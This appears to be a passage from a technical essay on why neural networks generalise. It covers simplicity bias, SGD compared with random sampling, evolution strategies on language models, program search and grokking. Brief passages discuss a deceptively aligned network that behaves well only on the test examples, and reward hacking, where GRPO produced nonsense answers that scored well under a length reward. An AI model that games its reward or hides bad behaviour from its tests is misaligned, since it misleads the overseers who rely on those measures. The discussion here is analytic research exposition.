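Even before training, the small network that learned to continue 011011011 is more likely to follow some rules than others. There are 16 possible rules for which bit to predict after 00, 01, 10 and 11. If we draw the network's three parameters independently from the same Gaussian distribution centred on zero, 55 per cent of the draws give one of the two constant rules, "always 1" or "always 0". About one draw in 68 gives a network that fits the sequence, and all of these networks predict 1 after 00, as the trained network did.

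A network's *parameter-function map* takes its weights to the function it computes. Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, measured this map for a network of about 2,000 weights, with seven binary inputs, two layers of 40 units and one binary output. Seven bits can form 128 inputs, so there are 2¹²⁸ (about 3 × 10³⁸) possible functions, and this network can compute almost all of them.

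They drew the weights up to ten billion times and counted how often each function came up. Many functions came up repeatedly. If all functions were equally likely, the chance of getting any function twice in that many draws would be about one in 7 × 10¹⁸. The frequencies fit a formula in which the *r*-th most common function has a probability of about 1/(89*r*), so the most common one should account for about one per cent of draws. If the formula holds for all 2¹²⁸ functions, their probabilities span about 39 orders of magnitude, though ten billion draws can confirm only the first ten or so.

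The functions with a high probability were all simple. Valle Pérez and his co-authors wrote each function's 128 outputs in a row and measured how much repeated patterns shortened the row's description. A row that alternates between 0 and 1 is simple by this measure, while a row of coin tosses is complex. Other measures, such as the size of the smallest logical expression for a function, gave similar results, and so did different ways of drawing the weights. Simple functions may be common because they leave many weights free to vary, much as a 20-bit program that needs only 5 of its bits leaves the other 15 free.

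Algorithmic information theory limits a function's probability to at most 2^(−*aK* + *b*), where *K* estimates the function's complexity and *a* and *b* depend on the network but not on the function. Valle Pérez and colleagues point out that any bias a network has must follow this pattern, but that the limit does not prove a particular network has a bias. They also found a strong correlation between probability and simplicity in a four-layer image network tested on 1,000 photographs.

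### Training compared with guessing

A preference in untrained networks matters only if training preserves it. In 2022, Chiang and colleagues tested this with several gradient-free methods, including Guess & Check, which draws random weights until the training loss falls below a threshold. Scherlis and Belrose (2025) report in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* that these methods generalised about as well as gradient descent, at least on the very simple tasks that Chiang's group tried.

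Guessing weights at random soon becomes too slow, because every extra training example rules out more of the guesses. In *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020) therefore calculated the sampling probabilities with Gaussian processes, an approximation that becomes exact for infinitely wide layers. To compare these probabilities with the results of SGD, they trained between ten thousand and a million copies of a network from different random starts. They stopped training each copy once it classified every training example correctly, then counted how often each set of predictions on the test examples occurred.

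The two sets of probabilities agreed closely for fully connected, convolutional and recurrent networks, for data that included handwritten digits and film reviews, and for SGD and four of its variants. Some of the functions that fit the training data were hundreds of orders of magnitude more probable than others. A tiny group of highly probable functions, with low error and low complexity, dominated the results of both methods. Mingard and colleagues concluded that the parameter-function map is the main reason trained networks generalise, and that any special property of SGD is secondary.

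At least for these networks, the result is hard to reconcile with the view that we need gradient descent to avoid many bad solutions. But the agreement was only approximate. Changing the optimizer or batch size shifted the probabilities slightly, and the paper mentions that Wenzel and colleagues found larger differences when they sampled finite-width networks instead of using the infinite-width approximation.

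Mingard's group treated two networks as the same function if they made the same predictions on the test examples, however much they differed elsewhere. By this definition, a deceptively aligned network that behaves well on every test example counts as the same function as an honest one. The experiment therefore supports using random draws in place of gradient descent to predict ordinary test error, but it can't show whether the two methods are equally likely to produce a network that behaves badly only outside the test examples.

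### When the preference for simplicity is weaker

Not every network favours simple functions strongly enough to generalise. In *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?*, Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2023) weakened this preference to see whether training would compensate. Their network again had seven binary inputs, but it had ten layers and used tanh, an S-shaped response function. Large random starting weights make such a network's behaviour chaotic and weaken its bias toward simple functions. The group trained 1,000 networks whose starting weights had a standard deviation of 1, and another 1,000 with a standard deviation of 8. They trained each network on 64 of the 128 inputs until it made no errors on those inputs, then tested it on the other 64.

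On simple targets, the networks with large starting weights made many more mistakes, and gradient descent did not make up for their weaker bias. Both kinds of network did poorly on very complex targets. A learner that chose at random among the 2⁶⁴ functions that fit the training data did no better than chance on any target.

The network with large starting weights still gave the simplest functions about 10²⁵ times the average probability, but that was not enough because there are so many complex functions. Each extra bit of complexity doubles the number of functions. If it also halves the probability of each one, the two effects cancel, and complex functions as a group are no more likely than simple ones. If each extra bit instead divides the probability by only 1.5, a given function is 4 × 10¹⁷ times as likely as one that is 100 bits more complex, but the more complex functions are collectively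 about three trillion times as likely as the simpler ones.

With small starting weights, the two effects did roughly cancel. Solomonoff induction also halves a program's prior probability for each extra bit, so the comparison between neural networks and ideal program search has some empirical support. However, the experiments measured complexity by looking for repeated patterns in a list of outputs. The short but long-running programs in Xu's argument may produce outputs with no visible pattern, so the experiments are no evidence that networks favour them.

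The tanh results are evidence against the claim that all networks have a strong simplicity bias, but they support the view that the bias comes from the architecture and the starting weights. The most common alternative to tanh is the ReLU unit, which outputs zero when its total input is negative and otherwise outputs the total unchanged. Changing the size of the starting weights hardly affected the simplicity bias of a ReLU network.

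The choice of optimizer has some effect on generalisation. Valle Pérez and his co-authors cited studies in which SGD and full-batch gradient descent differed in generalisation by at most a few per cent. Scherlis and Belrose note that Adam and similar methods, which adapt the step size for each weight, often generalise worse than plain SGD. They suggest that these methods partly undo the effect of the parameter-function map. Simple functions have an advantage because they occupy a lot of weight space, and a method that measures its steps by the change in the function instead of the change in the weights reduces that advantage.

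### Why random networks can generalise

Madhow and Wang (2026) prove in *Deep lifts* that a ReLU network drawn uniformly from those that fit the data can generalise even if it is far larger than necessary. Their main assumption is that some small network explains the data. Suppose the small network has 3 layers of 10 units, and the large one has 10 layers of 1,000 units and about ten million weights. The large network computes the small one's function if 10 units in each layer reproduce the small network's values and take no input from the other 990. This constrains the 1,000 incoming weights of each of those units, or about 100,000 weights in total. The other weights can take almost any value, so a huge number of large networks compute the small network's function.

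The theorem bounds the share of new inputs on which the random network is wrong. With *n* training examples, and leaving out constants and logarithms, the bound is *wdWD*/*n*, where *w* and *d* are the width and depth of the small network and *W* and *D* those of the large one. In the example this is 300,000/*n*, so the number of examples needed scales with 300,000, which is far below the ten million weights. A version that allows for wrong labels is much weaker. When a fixed share of the labels is wrong, the error bound is roughly *W* times that share, so with layers of 1,000 units it is useless once one label in a thousand is wrong.

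If Opt scored each weight setting by whether it fits the data and broke ties at random, it would be equivalent to this learner. It might then choose a large network's weights quite well, although the reasoning of Abbe, Kamath and colleagues implies that it would not. Madhow and Wang acknowledge that running such a learner is infeasible.

Scherlis and Belrose estimated how unlikely random sampling would be to find the trained behavior of Pythia, a small language model with 31 million weights. Starting from the trained weights, they moved in a random direction until the model's predictions changed by more than a small amount, and recorded the distance. They repeated this in many other directions and used the distances to estimate the volume of the region in which the model behaves almost identically. (Singular learning theory studies a related quantity, the rate at which such a volume shrinks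 as the allowed change gets smaller.) They estimated that a random draw from the distribution used to initialize Pythia's weights has about a one in 10 to the power of 360 million chance of landing in this region, which corresponds to a description length of about 1.2 billion bits.

The estimate is very uncertain. The region extends much further in a few directions than in most, and random directions usually miss those few, so the simplest form of the method can underestimate the volume by millions of orders of magnitude. Scherlis and Belrose reduced this error by sampling flatter directions more often, but they don't know how close their estimate is to the true volume.

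Scherlis and Belrose also compared two image networks of 3.4 million weights. They trained one normally and "poisoned" the other by rewarding it for mistakes on a separate set of images, much as Goldstein and colleagues had done. The poisoned network occupied a larger volume until about step 30,000 but a smaller one by the end of training, as we would expect if functions that generalise well take up more of weight space. Scherlis and Belrose think training a real network probably does not amount to sampling at random from the weights that fit the training data. They find it more plausible that the chance of training ending in a particular low-loss region is roughly proportional to that region's size, but say this needs more research.

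### Evolution strategies on language models

Random mutation has recently worked on much larger networks, but only after gradient descent had trained them. *Evolution strategies* are a form of local search that scores random changes to the weights. Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, applied them to language models with up to eight billion weights. In each round, they made 30 copies of the model and added a little random noise ε to every weight of each copy. They gave each copy a reward *R* for its answers, and converted the rewards into scores *Z* by subtracting the average and dividing by the standard deviation. The weights θ then changed by

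θ ← θ + α × (1/30) Σ *Zᵢεᵢ*,

where α sets the size of the step. The model thus moves toward the noise that helped and away from the noise that hurt.

On average, the method's step points along the gradient of a smoothed objective, the average reward over nearby weight settings. It differs from ordinary training mainly in estimating the gradient without backpropagation. Thirty copies were enough, which was surprising because earlier researchers had used 10,000 or more for networks with only a few million weights.

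The baselines were PPO and GRPO, two standard methods of reinforcement learning, which trains a model on rewards for its own outputs. In GRPO, the model writes several answers to each question, and a gradient step makes the better ones more likely. The task was Countdown, in which the model must write an arithmetic expression that combines given numbers to reach a target. For example, 100, 50, 6 and 3 make 950 as 100 × (6 + 3) + 50. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for four of the seven models. The GRPO results use 30 answers per question.

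| Model | Before | PPO | GRPO | Evolution strategies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Qwen 2.5, 0.5 billion weights** | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 14.4 |
| **Qwen 2.5, 3 billion** | 10.0 | 20.1 | 32.5 | 60.5 |
| **Qwen 2.5, 7 billion** | 31.2 | 55.1 | 52.8 | 66.8 |
| **Llama 3.1, 8 billion** | 8.1 | 42.8 | 51.3 | 61.2 |

Qiu and colleagues also trained a seven-billion-weight model to give short answers. The reward depended only on how close the answer's length was to that of a correct answer, so a string of three symbols scored as well as "Red" when the question asked for a primary colour. GRPO sometimes produced short nonsense, but only when there was little or no penalty for departing from the original model's behaviour. This is an example of *reward hacking*, or scoring well on the measured objective in a way its designers did not intend. Evolution strategies reached similar rewards without the penalty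 and did not produce nonsense.

The paper's explanation is that evolution strategies reward a whole neighbourhood of weight settings, and a trick that works only with very particular weights fails in most of the noisy copies. This is plausible, but the evidence comes from one model and one task, with four runs per setting. Even if the explanation is right, evolution strategies would not protect against a reward hack that still works when the weights change a little. Opt has no neighbourhoods to average over, and under this reward it could return the nonsense as readily as the right answer.

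In a later comparison, evolution strategies did better than GRPO on one measure but not another. Ba, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning*, trained models on school mathematics problems, with equal computation for each method, and tested them on six benchmarks. The average score of a three-billion-weight Llama model on a single attempt rose from 44.1 to 47.1 per cent with GRPO and to 45.9 with evolution strategies. But the share of questions with at least one right answer in 32 attempts fell from 78.6 to 77.0 per cent with GRPO and rose to 80.4 with evolution strategies. GRPO seems to narrow the range of answers a model gives, while evolution strategies seem to keep more variety.

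Evolution strategies also moved the weights 41 to 44 times as far as GRPO in the four models that Ba and colleagues measured. Some such drift is unavoidable, because with seven billion weights, a step built from 30 random directions has a cosine of only about 0.00007 with the true gradient, so nearly all of the step is perpendicular to the gradient. The method can work only if most of this perpendicular movement is harmless. It seems to be, since Ba's group could undo most of the small weight changes with little effect on the trained skill.

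Researchers disagree about whether the drift damages other skills. *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs* (2026) argues that it does. Ba and colleagues found that performance on other tasks mostly held up, and they attribute earlier reports of forgetting to overfitting on a small training set. They acknowledge that repeated training on new tasks might still cause damage.

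### Random guesses near a trained model

Gan and Isola (2026) dropped the step-by-step search in *Neural Thickets*. They created up to 5,000 copies of a trained language model, each with random changes to its weights, and scored each copy on a small set of problems. They then answered new problems by taking a vote among the best 50. With the same amount of training computation, this mostly matched or beat PPO, GRPO and evolution strategies on models of up to eight billion weights. Voting explains part of the success, however, and the other methods also improved with a vote over 50 answers.

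The same procedure scored close to zero at every model size when it started from untrained weights. It also failed on a pretrained model with 0.1 billion weights and began to work well only at around 1.5 billion. The share of random changes that improved a pretrained model rose with the model's size. Ba's group found a related pattern with evolution strategies. Cutting the population from 64 copies to 16 lowered the reward by 0.035 for a model with half a billion weights, but by only 0.003 for one with three billion.

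Gan and Isola reproduced the effect in a small network that predicts the next value of a curve. Without pretraining, random changes to the network's weights hardly affected its predictions. After pretraining on many kinds of curve, random changes produced many different continuations, some of which fitted a new straight line well. After pretraining on straight lines alone, the network already predicted the line almost perfectly, so random changes didn't improve its predictions. Pretraining on a variety of tasks seems to matter because it leaves weight settings suited to particular tasks close to the pretrained weights.

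A rough count of bits shows how much random guessing near a trained model depends on that starting point. Choosing the best 50 of 5,000 random changes supplies at most about 400 bits of information. Scherlis and Belrose estimated that finding Pythia, a far smaller model, by random guessing would take 1.2 billion bits. Success near a trained model is therefore no evidence that random guessing could have produced that model.

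It is also unclear how much models learn from the guesses. On school mathematics, the procedure scored 86.7 per cent with a three-billion-weight model. Problems that the original model had solved but answered in the wrong format accounted for 19.0 percentage points of that score, and problems it had got wrong accounted for 12.3. *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* (2026) repeated the search on 18 models with 300 random changes each, and tested the best 20 on problems not used to choose them. On the same kind of mathematics, some of the chosen changes still helped in 12 of the 18 models, but on average only a fifth of the chosen changes helped.

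## Experiments that run program search and gradient training on the same tasks

Random guesses near a trained language model's weights can work because gradient descent has already supplied most of the information. In the most direct comparison between program search and gradient training, the search also drew much of its information from gradient descent. Singhal and colleagues gave both methods the same labelled examples, but the candidate programs came from a language model trained by gradient descent.

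### Programs written by a language model

Singhal and colleagues tested candidate programs on data, as length-first enumeration does, but replaced its impossibly long list of candidates with a handful written by a language model that had been shown some examples. Each task had 200 labelled examples. The model, GPT-5 in the main experiments, was given 100 of them and wrote a short Python function to reproduce the labels, making up to five attempts. An ordinary program then ran each function on the other 100 examples and kept the one with the fewest errors.

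The test works even if nobody trusts the model, because a function that is wrong on 5 per cent of inputs has only a 0.6 per cent chance of labelling all 100 fresh examples correctly. But the search needs a model that often produces a correct function. For a 95 per cent chance that at least one of five functions is correct, each needs about a 45 per cent chance of being correct.

The thirteen tasks were yes-or-no questions, mostly about strings of 100 bits or digits. Several were parities. Others asked whether a string contains a certain pattern, whether it is a palindrome, whether two kinds of brackets match up, or whether a 100-digit number is prime. The researchers tried to remove shortcuts, such as by making each non-palindrome one bit different from a palindrome and using only numbers that ended in 1, 3, 7 or 9, prime or not. Half the answers in each task were "yes", so guessing would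 score 50 per cent.

For comparison, they trained three language models with 1 to 1.7 billion weights, both from random starting weights and by fine-tuning the pretrained versions. They also gave GPT-5 all 200 examples and asked it to label new inputs directly. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on six of the tasks. The first two columns show results for the best of the three models. "Tools" means that GPT-5 could write and run code before answering.

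| Task | Trained from scratch | Fine-tuned | GPT-5 labels, tools | GPT-5 programs, no tools | GPT-5 programs, tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Parity of the first 50 bits** | 50.6 | 51.3 | 88.0 | 51.1 | 100 |
| **Parity of 10 hidden bits** | 51.3 | 50.7 | 79.0 | 50.4 | 100 |
| **Palindromes** | 51.6 | 49.7 | 91.0 | 50.0 | 100 |
| **Two kinds of brackets** | 51.5 | 52.7 | 59.0 | 79.9 | 100 |
| **Prime numbers** | 58.8 | 58.9 | 62.0 | 52.9 | 100 |
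| **Numbers that are prime after adding 47** | 56.0 | 60.3 | 56.0 | 64.0 | 80.6 |

GPT-5's programs were perfect on ten of the thirteen tasks when it had tools, but without them they were perfect on only one and close to chance on eight. The five submitted functions are therefore only a small part of the search, most of which seems to happen while the model writes and runs code. In one recorded run, it found the ten hidden bits by treating the examples as linear equations and solving them. A hundred random equations in a hundred unknowns have about two solutions on average, and the one that uses only ten bits is easy to pick out. In a run on prime numbers, it tried rules about individual digits, then remainders after division, and finally the Miller–Rabin test, a standard method for recognising primes.

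The Miller–Rabin test is well known and was presumably in GPT-5's training data, so GPT-5 did not have to invent it. Adding 47 to a number before testing it makes the program only a few symbols longer, but accuracy fell from 100 to 80.6 per cent. This suggests that a rule's difficulty for this kind of search depends more on how easily the model recognises it than on its description length. Opt and length-first enumeration do not depend on familiarity in this way.

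A program search without a language model did much worse, so GPT-5's success can't come just from searching over discrete programs. Singhal's group also evolved logical expressions by mutating and recombining them, selecting for accuracy with a small penalty on size. The parity of three hidden bits takes only two operations to write, but the evolved expressions scored 47 per cent on it. With up to 500 expressions over 80 generations, the search tried at most about 40,000 candidates, while there are 161,700 ways to choose three bits out of 100. As we would expect from the theorems about parities, evolution had no partial successes to build on.

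The networks trained by gradient descent also had very few examples, only 200 for a billion weights. The researchers therefore trained a smaller network, with 75 million weights, on 100,000 examples of three of the tasks. It fitted the training data almost perfectly, but on new examples it stayed near chance on the parity of ten hidden bits and reached only about 60 per cent on prime numbers. The third task changes each bit according to its neighbours and then takes the parity of the result. The network scored 99.9 per cent with inputs of 20 bits and 50.3 per cent with 25. There are only about a million strings of 20 bits, so the training set could cover almost a tenth of them.

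In another experiment, every method learned from inputs of length 10 and was then tested on inputs of up to length 100. The trained networks were often accurate at length 10, but their accuracy fell towards 50 per cent as the inputs grew. GPT-5's programs mostly stayed accurate, and for pattern matching and the parity of three hidden bits it wrote functions that work at any length. A Python loop can run over any number of symbols, so a program that states the rule as a loop needs no examples of longer inputs. Most of the paper's other comparisons used training and test inputs of the same length. In one pattern task, the accuracy of networks trained from scratch fell from 97.5 per cent at 20 bits to 55.1 per cent at 100, but this shows only that the pattern is harder to learn from 200 examples when the string is longer.

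On ordinary tables of data, where no short exact rule is likely to exist, the advantage largely disappeared. The tasks included predicting people's incomes and whether mushrooms are edible. Writing programs gave the best result on one of the five datasets, and standard methods did best on the other four. Searching with GPT-5 took 2.1 seconds per training example, about three times as long as training a network from scratch, not counting the enormous amount of computation used to train GPT-5.

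### Networks scored by description length

Program search can do well without a language model if the objective is right and there is enough computation. Lan, Geyer and colleagues (2021), in *Minimum Description Length Recurrent Neural Networks*, searched for networks that minimise

|*G*| + |*D* : *G*|.

Here |*G*| is the number of bits needed to write down the network *G*, and |*D* : *G*| is the number of bits needed to encode the training data *D* using the network's predictions. For example, a symbol that the network gave a probability of 1/8 takes 3 bits to encode, and one that it predicted with certainty takes none. Every unit and connection adds to |*G*|. The weights are fractions, and 2/5 takes fewer bits to write down than 17/43. A larger network is therefore better only if it saves more bits on the data than it adds to |*G*|.

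Lan's group used a genetic algorithm because gradient descent can't add or remove units. They kept 125,000 networks in 250 groups that occasionally exchanged members. At each step, the algorithm picked two networks from a group, replaced the worse one with a copy of the better one, and made a random change to the copy. The change could add or remove a unit or connection, alter a weight, or replace a unit's response function. A run lasted 25,000 generations and tested about three billion networks. For comparison, the group trained standard recurrent networks, which read one symbol at a time and carry some values forward to the next step. They tried 84 configurations three times each, with 1,000 gradient steps per run, or about 250,000 steps in all. More training might have helped these networks.

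One task was to predict the next symbol in strings made of some number of *a*'s followed by the same number of *b*'s. The larger training set had 500 strings with at most 22 *a*'s each, and the test strings had between 23 and 1,023. The search found a network whose single hidden unit counts up by 1 for each *a* and down by 1 for each *b*. The network predicts the end of the string when the count returns to zero. Lan and colleagues proved that its probabilities are correct to within one part in a million for strings of any length.

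The best standard network scored 99.8 per cent on the symbols that can be predicted with certainty. A network that always predicted another *b* and never the end of the string would get about the same score, because the average test string has more than 500 *b*'s and only the last step requires counting.

The search also found provably exact networks for several other tasks. One adds binary numbers of any length and keeps the carry in a single unit, although its training data included only numbers up to 20. The best standard network got 79.4 per cent of the test answers right.

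In a further experiment, Lan and colleagues changed only the objective of the genetic search. The results show why ordinary training objectives do not lead to such networks. L1 and L2 are common penalties on large weights, L1 based on their absolute values and L2 on their squares. The table gives losses in bits per symbol on the *a*-and-*b* task.

| Objective | Training loss | Test loss | Hidden units | Connections |
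|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Fit to the data only** | 0.373 | Infinite | 126 | 299 |
| **Fit and L1** | 0.376 | 0.553 | 6 | 23 |
| **Fit and L2** | 0.375 | Infinite | 6 | 33 |
| **Fit and description length** | 0.381 | 0.258 | 1 | 7 |

The exact network has the worst training loss of the four because a network can lower its training loss by learning chance patterns in a finite sample. For instance, no training string has a 23rd *a*, so giving one a probability of zero lowers the training loss. But every test string has a 23rd *a*, which would make that network's test loss infinite. Five hundred strings of this kind contain about 3,800 symbols, so the network with 126 hidden units saves only about 30 bits on the data. Describing its 299 connections takes far more bits than that, so it scores worse on the full objective.

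A better optimizer would not solve this problem. If Opt minimised only the training loss, it would never return the exact network, because other networks have a lower loss. *Bridging the Empirical-Theoretical Gap in Neural Network Formal Language Learning* (2024) applied the same idea to LSTMs, a standard kind of recurrent network. According to the summary in *A Minimum Description Length Approach to Regularization in Neural Networks* (2025), trained LSTMs failed to learn the *a*-and-*b* rule with either L1 or L2 regularization, although weights that implement it existed, and only the description-length objective had the correct solution as a minimum.

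The genetic search can also miss a network that scores better on its objective. Matching two kinds of brackets requires a stack, a memory that returns the most recent item first. Lan's group built a network with a working stack by hand, with a description length of 147,804 bits. The search, with twice the usual number of networks, found nothing shorter than 148,497 bits. Lan and colleagues suggest that a stack may be useless until it is complete, in which case no series of improvements would lead to it. A genetic algorithm is a local search, so like gradient descent, it can fail to reach a better solution. Opt would have returned the handmade network or something better.

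### Two ways to the same picture

The counter handles every *a* and *b* with a single unit, while another network might use separate units for short and long strings. Networks can differ in this way even when their outputs are identical. In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (2025), Kumar, Clune, Lehman and Stanley compared small networks that draw the same image. Each network takes a point's coordinates and returns its colour, so the researchers could also display what each hidden unit computes as an image. Some of the networks came from open-ended evolution, in which people repeatedly chose images they found interesting and bred new ones from them. The researchers used gradient descent to train the others to reproduce the evolved images.

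The evolved and trained networks produced matching images, but their hidden units looked very different. Kumar and colleagues describe the trained networks as having a *fractured entangled representation*. It is fractured because the information behind a single regularity is split into disconnected pieces, and entangled because parts that should be independent affect each other. The evolved networks came closer to a *unified* representation, which captures each regularity once and keeps it separate from the others.

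In a network that draws a symmetrical face using a unified representation, one unit might compute the distance from the centre line, and both eyes would depend on it. Changing one weight could then widen both eyes without changing the mouth. In a fractured representation, each eye has its own units, and no single part of the network represents the symmetry. If the representation is also entangled, a change to the left eye may distort the mouth.

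The difference would not be visible in the output. *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025) makes the more general point that a network may do well on the usual data even though its internal structure does not match the process that produced the data. The difference would matter if someone wanted to modify the network or train it further on a related image.

The comparison has several weaknesses as evidence about program search. The networks differed in more than the search method, because those trained by gradient descent had a target image from the start and the evolved ones had none. The people who bred the networks may also have preferred images that varied in sensible ways, which would favour unified networks whatever the search method. To separate the effects of the search method and the target, researchers could evolve networks towards a fixed image, or use gradient descent to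 learn the series of images that led up to it. The experiment also used very small networks that each draw one image, so it doesn't show whether language models, which learn from a vast range of text, are fractured to the same degree. Kumar and colleagues present that idea as a hypothesis.

Opt would have no reason to prefer a unified network either, if U measured only how well the image matches.

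### Training a network on random programs

Another line of work tries to make gradient training imitate an ideal program search. In *Learning Universal Predictors* (2024), Grau-Moya and colleagues ran random programs on universal Turing machines, which are simple models of a general-purpose computer, and trained networks to predict the programs' output. They limited the programs' length and running time to keep this feasible.

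Suppose the generator chooses between two programs. With probability 3/4 it picks one that repeats 0101, and otherwise it picks one that repeats 0100. After 010, either program could be running, so the prediction with the lowest expected loss assigns a probability of 3/4 to the next symbol being 1. That symbol then identifies the program. A network that has learned to predict this way does a small Bayesian calculation on each new sequence without changing its weights. If the generator uses all programs and favours short ones in the right proportion, the best possible predictor is Solomonoff induction.

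Grau-Moya and colleagues concluded that such data can train networks to use general prediction strategies. Later papers have examined how much of the ideal method's guarantee still holds for a trained network. *Approximate Solomonoff Induction* (Li and Teng, 2026) considers a predictor whose expected loss is at most η bits above the minimum. Averaged over programs drawn from the training distribution, its extra prediction error is at most proportional to η. For a single program with prior weight *w*, however, the extra error can be as large as a constant times η/*w*.

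The proof shows that a predictor can have a tiny average loss and still fail badly on a particular program. For example, suppose an opening sequence comes up once in a million times in training, and the predictor is changed to guess at random for the 10,000 bits after it. This adds at most 10,000 bits of loss each time the opening appears, or 0.01 bits on average. But if a program always begins with that opening, the predictor fails on it for 10,000 bits in a row. Solomonoff induction can't fail in this way, because its total error on any program is at most proportional to the program's length.

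Li and Teng show that a low loss permits this kind of failure, but trained networks may not actually fail this way. Their theorem also shows that if no program is more than *C* times as common in use as in training, the extra error grows only in proportion to *C* times η, plus a term that depends on the logarithm of *C*. Developers can therefore protect a rare but important kind of task by including more of it in the training data.

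Other writers doubt that Solomonoff induction is a useful ideal for machine learning. The chapter *Solomonoff induction* (2026) argues that no learning method is truly universal. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026) reads the experiment of Grau-Moya's group as an attempt to learn the prior itself, and describes an ideal way to do so, which is also uncomputable. The paper cites an argument by Sterkenburg that no computable approximation can have any of Solomonoff induction's optimality properties. The two-program example shows that gradient training can still produce a network that weighs explanations sensibly, at least for the kinds of program that are common in its training data.

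### Which differences recur

The methods differ most clearly on inputs longer than any in the training data. GPT-5's functions and Lan's counting networks often still worked on these inputs, while the networks trained by gradient descent mostly did not. However, the two successful methods used loops or counters and searched for short, exact rules, and the researchers had chosen tasks that have such rules. The failures on ordinary tables and on the stack show how much the result depends on that choice and on whether the search can reach the rule.

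Reuse of parts also recurs, but it may be due more to the objective than to the kind of search. The same genetic algorithm that found one counter built a network with 126 hidden units when the objective did not penalize size. In Kumar's experiment, the evolved networks had unified parts without any explicit penalty for size, but they also had no fixed target. None of these experiments switches from program search to gradient descent while keeping the objective, the space of candidates and the starting knowledge the same, so it is hard to say how much of any difference is due to the gradients themselves.

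Program search took a lot of computation in both experiments that found exact rules. Lan's method tested billions of networks to find one with a single hidden unit. Singhal's needed only five submitted functions, but it relied on a model whose training had already used far more computation than all the other networks in the comparison combined. Such a model makes program search practical for rules that resemble ones people have already written down. For unfamiliar rules where partial solutions earn no credit, neither a genetic algorithm nor gradient descent offers a general way to avoid testing a long list of candidates.

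## What researchers find inside trained networks

Kumar and colleagues' evolved and trained networks produced the same picture but had very different hidden units, so comparing outputs can't show how closely training resembles program search. If the resemblance is real, a trained network should contain something like a program. Researchers in *mechanistic interpretability* look for one by working out what the parts of a network compute and how those parts work together. They have found complete and exact procedures in a few small networks, and less tidy mechanisms in language models.

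### Deep learning as a search for programs

In *Deep learning as program synthesis* (January 2026), Zach Furman makes an explicit case for the hypothesis that deep learning works because it is a tractable form of program synthesis, a search for simple programs that are built from reusable parts and explain the data. He says that the idea is common among researchers at the leading laboratories, though few write it down, and that the evidence for it is incomplete.

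Furman uses "program" to mean a computation composed of simple pieces, each of which takes only a few inputs. Every network's architecture already has this form, so his claim must involve something more. He compares the architecture to a chip with a generic grid of logic components, which an engineer configures into a particular circuit. Training configures the network, and he calls the result the *effective program*. It is more abstract than the weights but more specific than the input-output function. For example, two networks can compute the same function with different programs if one stores every answer in an addition table and the other calculates the answers. If the second network has a unit that never becomes active, changing the weights leading out of that unit affects neither the program nor the function.

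One commenter doubted that the middle level was needed, arguing that a network with its weights is already a program and that all networks of one architecture are equally long, so "simple program" must mean "simple function". Furman replied that each training step starts from one specific implementation. Two networks that compute the same function have the same loss, but their gradients can differ, so after further training they can compute different functions.

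A researcher with a doctorate from a program-synthesis laboratory objected more bluntly that the thesis was either obvious or misnamed. People in the field commonly see programs as fancy curves, and learning them as a general kind of curve-fitting. The term "program synthesis" already refers to practical techniques for generating programs from specifications or examples, including the brute-force enumeration that Furman wanted to contrast with deep learning. The researcher suggested "program induction" instead.

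Furman answered that the first complaint had his claim backwards. He was claiming that deep learning, which looks like ordinary function-fitting, behaves like a search for simple programs without being given that objective. The converse, that a search for programs is a search for functions, is nearly trivial. Polynomial regression does not behave like a search for simple programs, because the user has already restricted it to a narrow family of functions. He agreed that "induction" was closer to the existing literature, but kept "synthesis" because he expects gradient descent to build a program piece by piece.

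The researcher then wondered who didn't already believe this, and expected networks to find a "simple-ish solution but not the simplest". That expectation matters because arguments about ideal searches often depend on the search returning the simplest program.

### Addition on a circle

The clearest example of a program inside a network is a procedure for adding numbers modulo 113, where the count returns to 0 after 112, much as a clock returns to 1 after 12. The network comes from Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*. Furman credits it, apparently by mistake, to Power, Burda and colleagues (2022), in *Grokking*. They first reported the behaviour it illustrates, but they worked modulo 97 and used a two-layer transformer. (A transformer is the kind of network behind current language models. Its *attention* layers move information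 between positions in the input.)

Nanda's group trained a one-layer transformer on 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers. The network received each number as an arbitrary symbol, with no indication that 5 comes after 4. It soon got every training pair right but did badly on the rest. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on the unseen pairs rose to nearly 100 per cent. Power's group had named this late jump *grokking*.

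The network represented numbers as angles. In a simpler example with seven numbers instead of 113, they are spaced evenly around a circle, 51.4° apart, with 0 at 0°, 3 at 154.3° and 5 at 257.1°. Adding the angles for 3 and 5 gives 411.4°, which is one full turn plus 51.4°. That is the position of 1, which is also the remainder when 3 + 5 is divided by 7.

The network stores each position as a cosine and a sine, so it combines them with the identity cos(*x* + *y*) = cos *x* cos *y* − sin *x* sin *y*, and a similar one for the sine. For 3 and 5 this gives (−0.90)(−0.22) − (0.43)(−0.97) = 0.62, the cosine of 51.4°. It then gives each possible answer *c* a score made up of terms of the form

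cos(2π*k*(*a* + *b* − *c*)/*p*),

where *p* is the modulus and *k* is the number of times the numbers wind around the circle. A cosine reaches its maximum of 1 only when the angle is zero or a whole number of turns. Since *p* is prime and *k* is smaller than *p*, this happens only when *c* equals *a* + *b* or differs from it by a multiple of *p*. The scores for 3 + 5 modulo 7 are:

| Answer *c* | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
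|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ***k* = 1** | 0.62 | 1 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.90 | −0.22 |
| ***k* = 2** | −0.22 | 1 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | 0.62 | −0.90 |
| ***k* = 3** | −0.90 | 1 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.22 | 0.62 |
| **Total** | −0.5 | 3 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 |

Any one row is enough to pick out the right answer, but the total does so by a wider margin. The wider margin matters much more with 113 numbers. With *k* = 1 alone, the right answer scores 1 and its neighbour scores 0.998. The trained network used five values of *k* (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52). If they count equally, the right answer scores 5 and its neighbour scores about −2.

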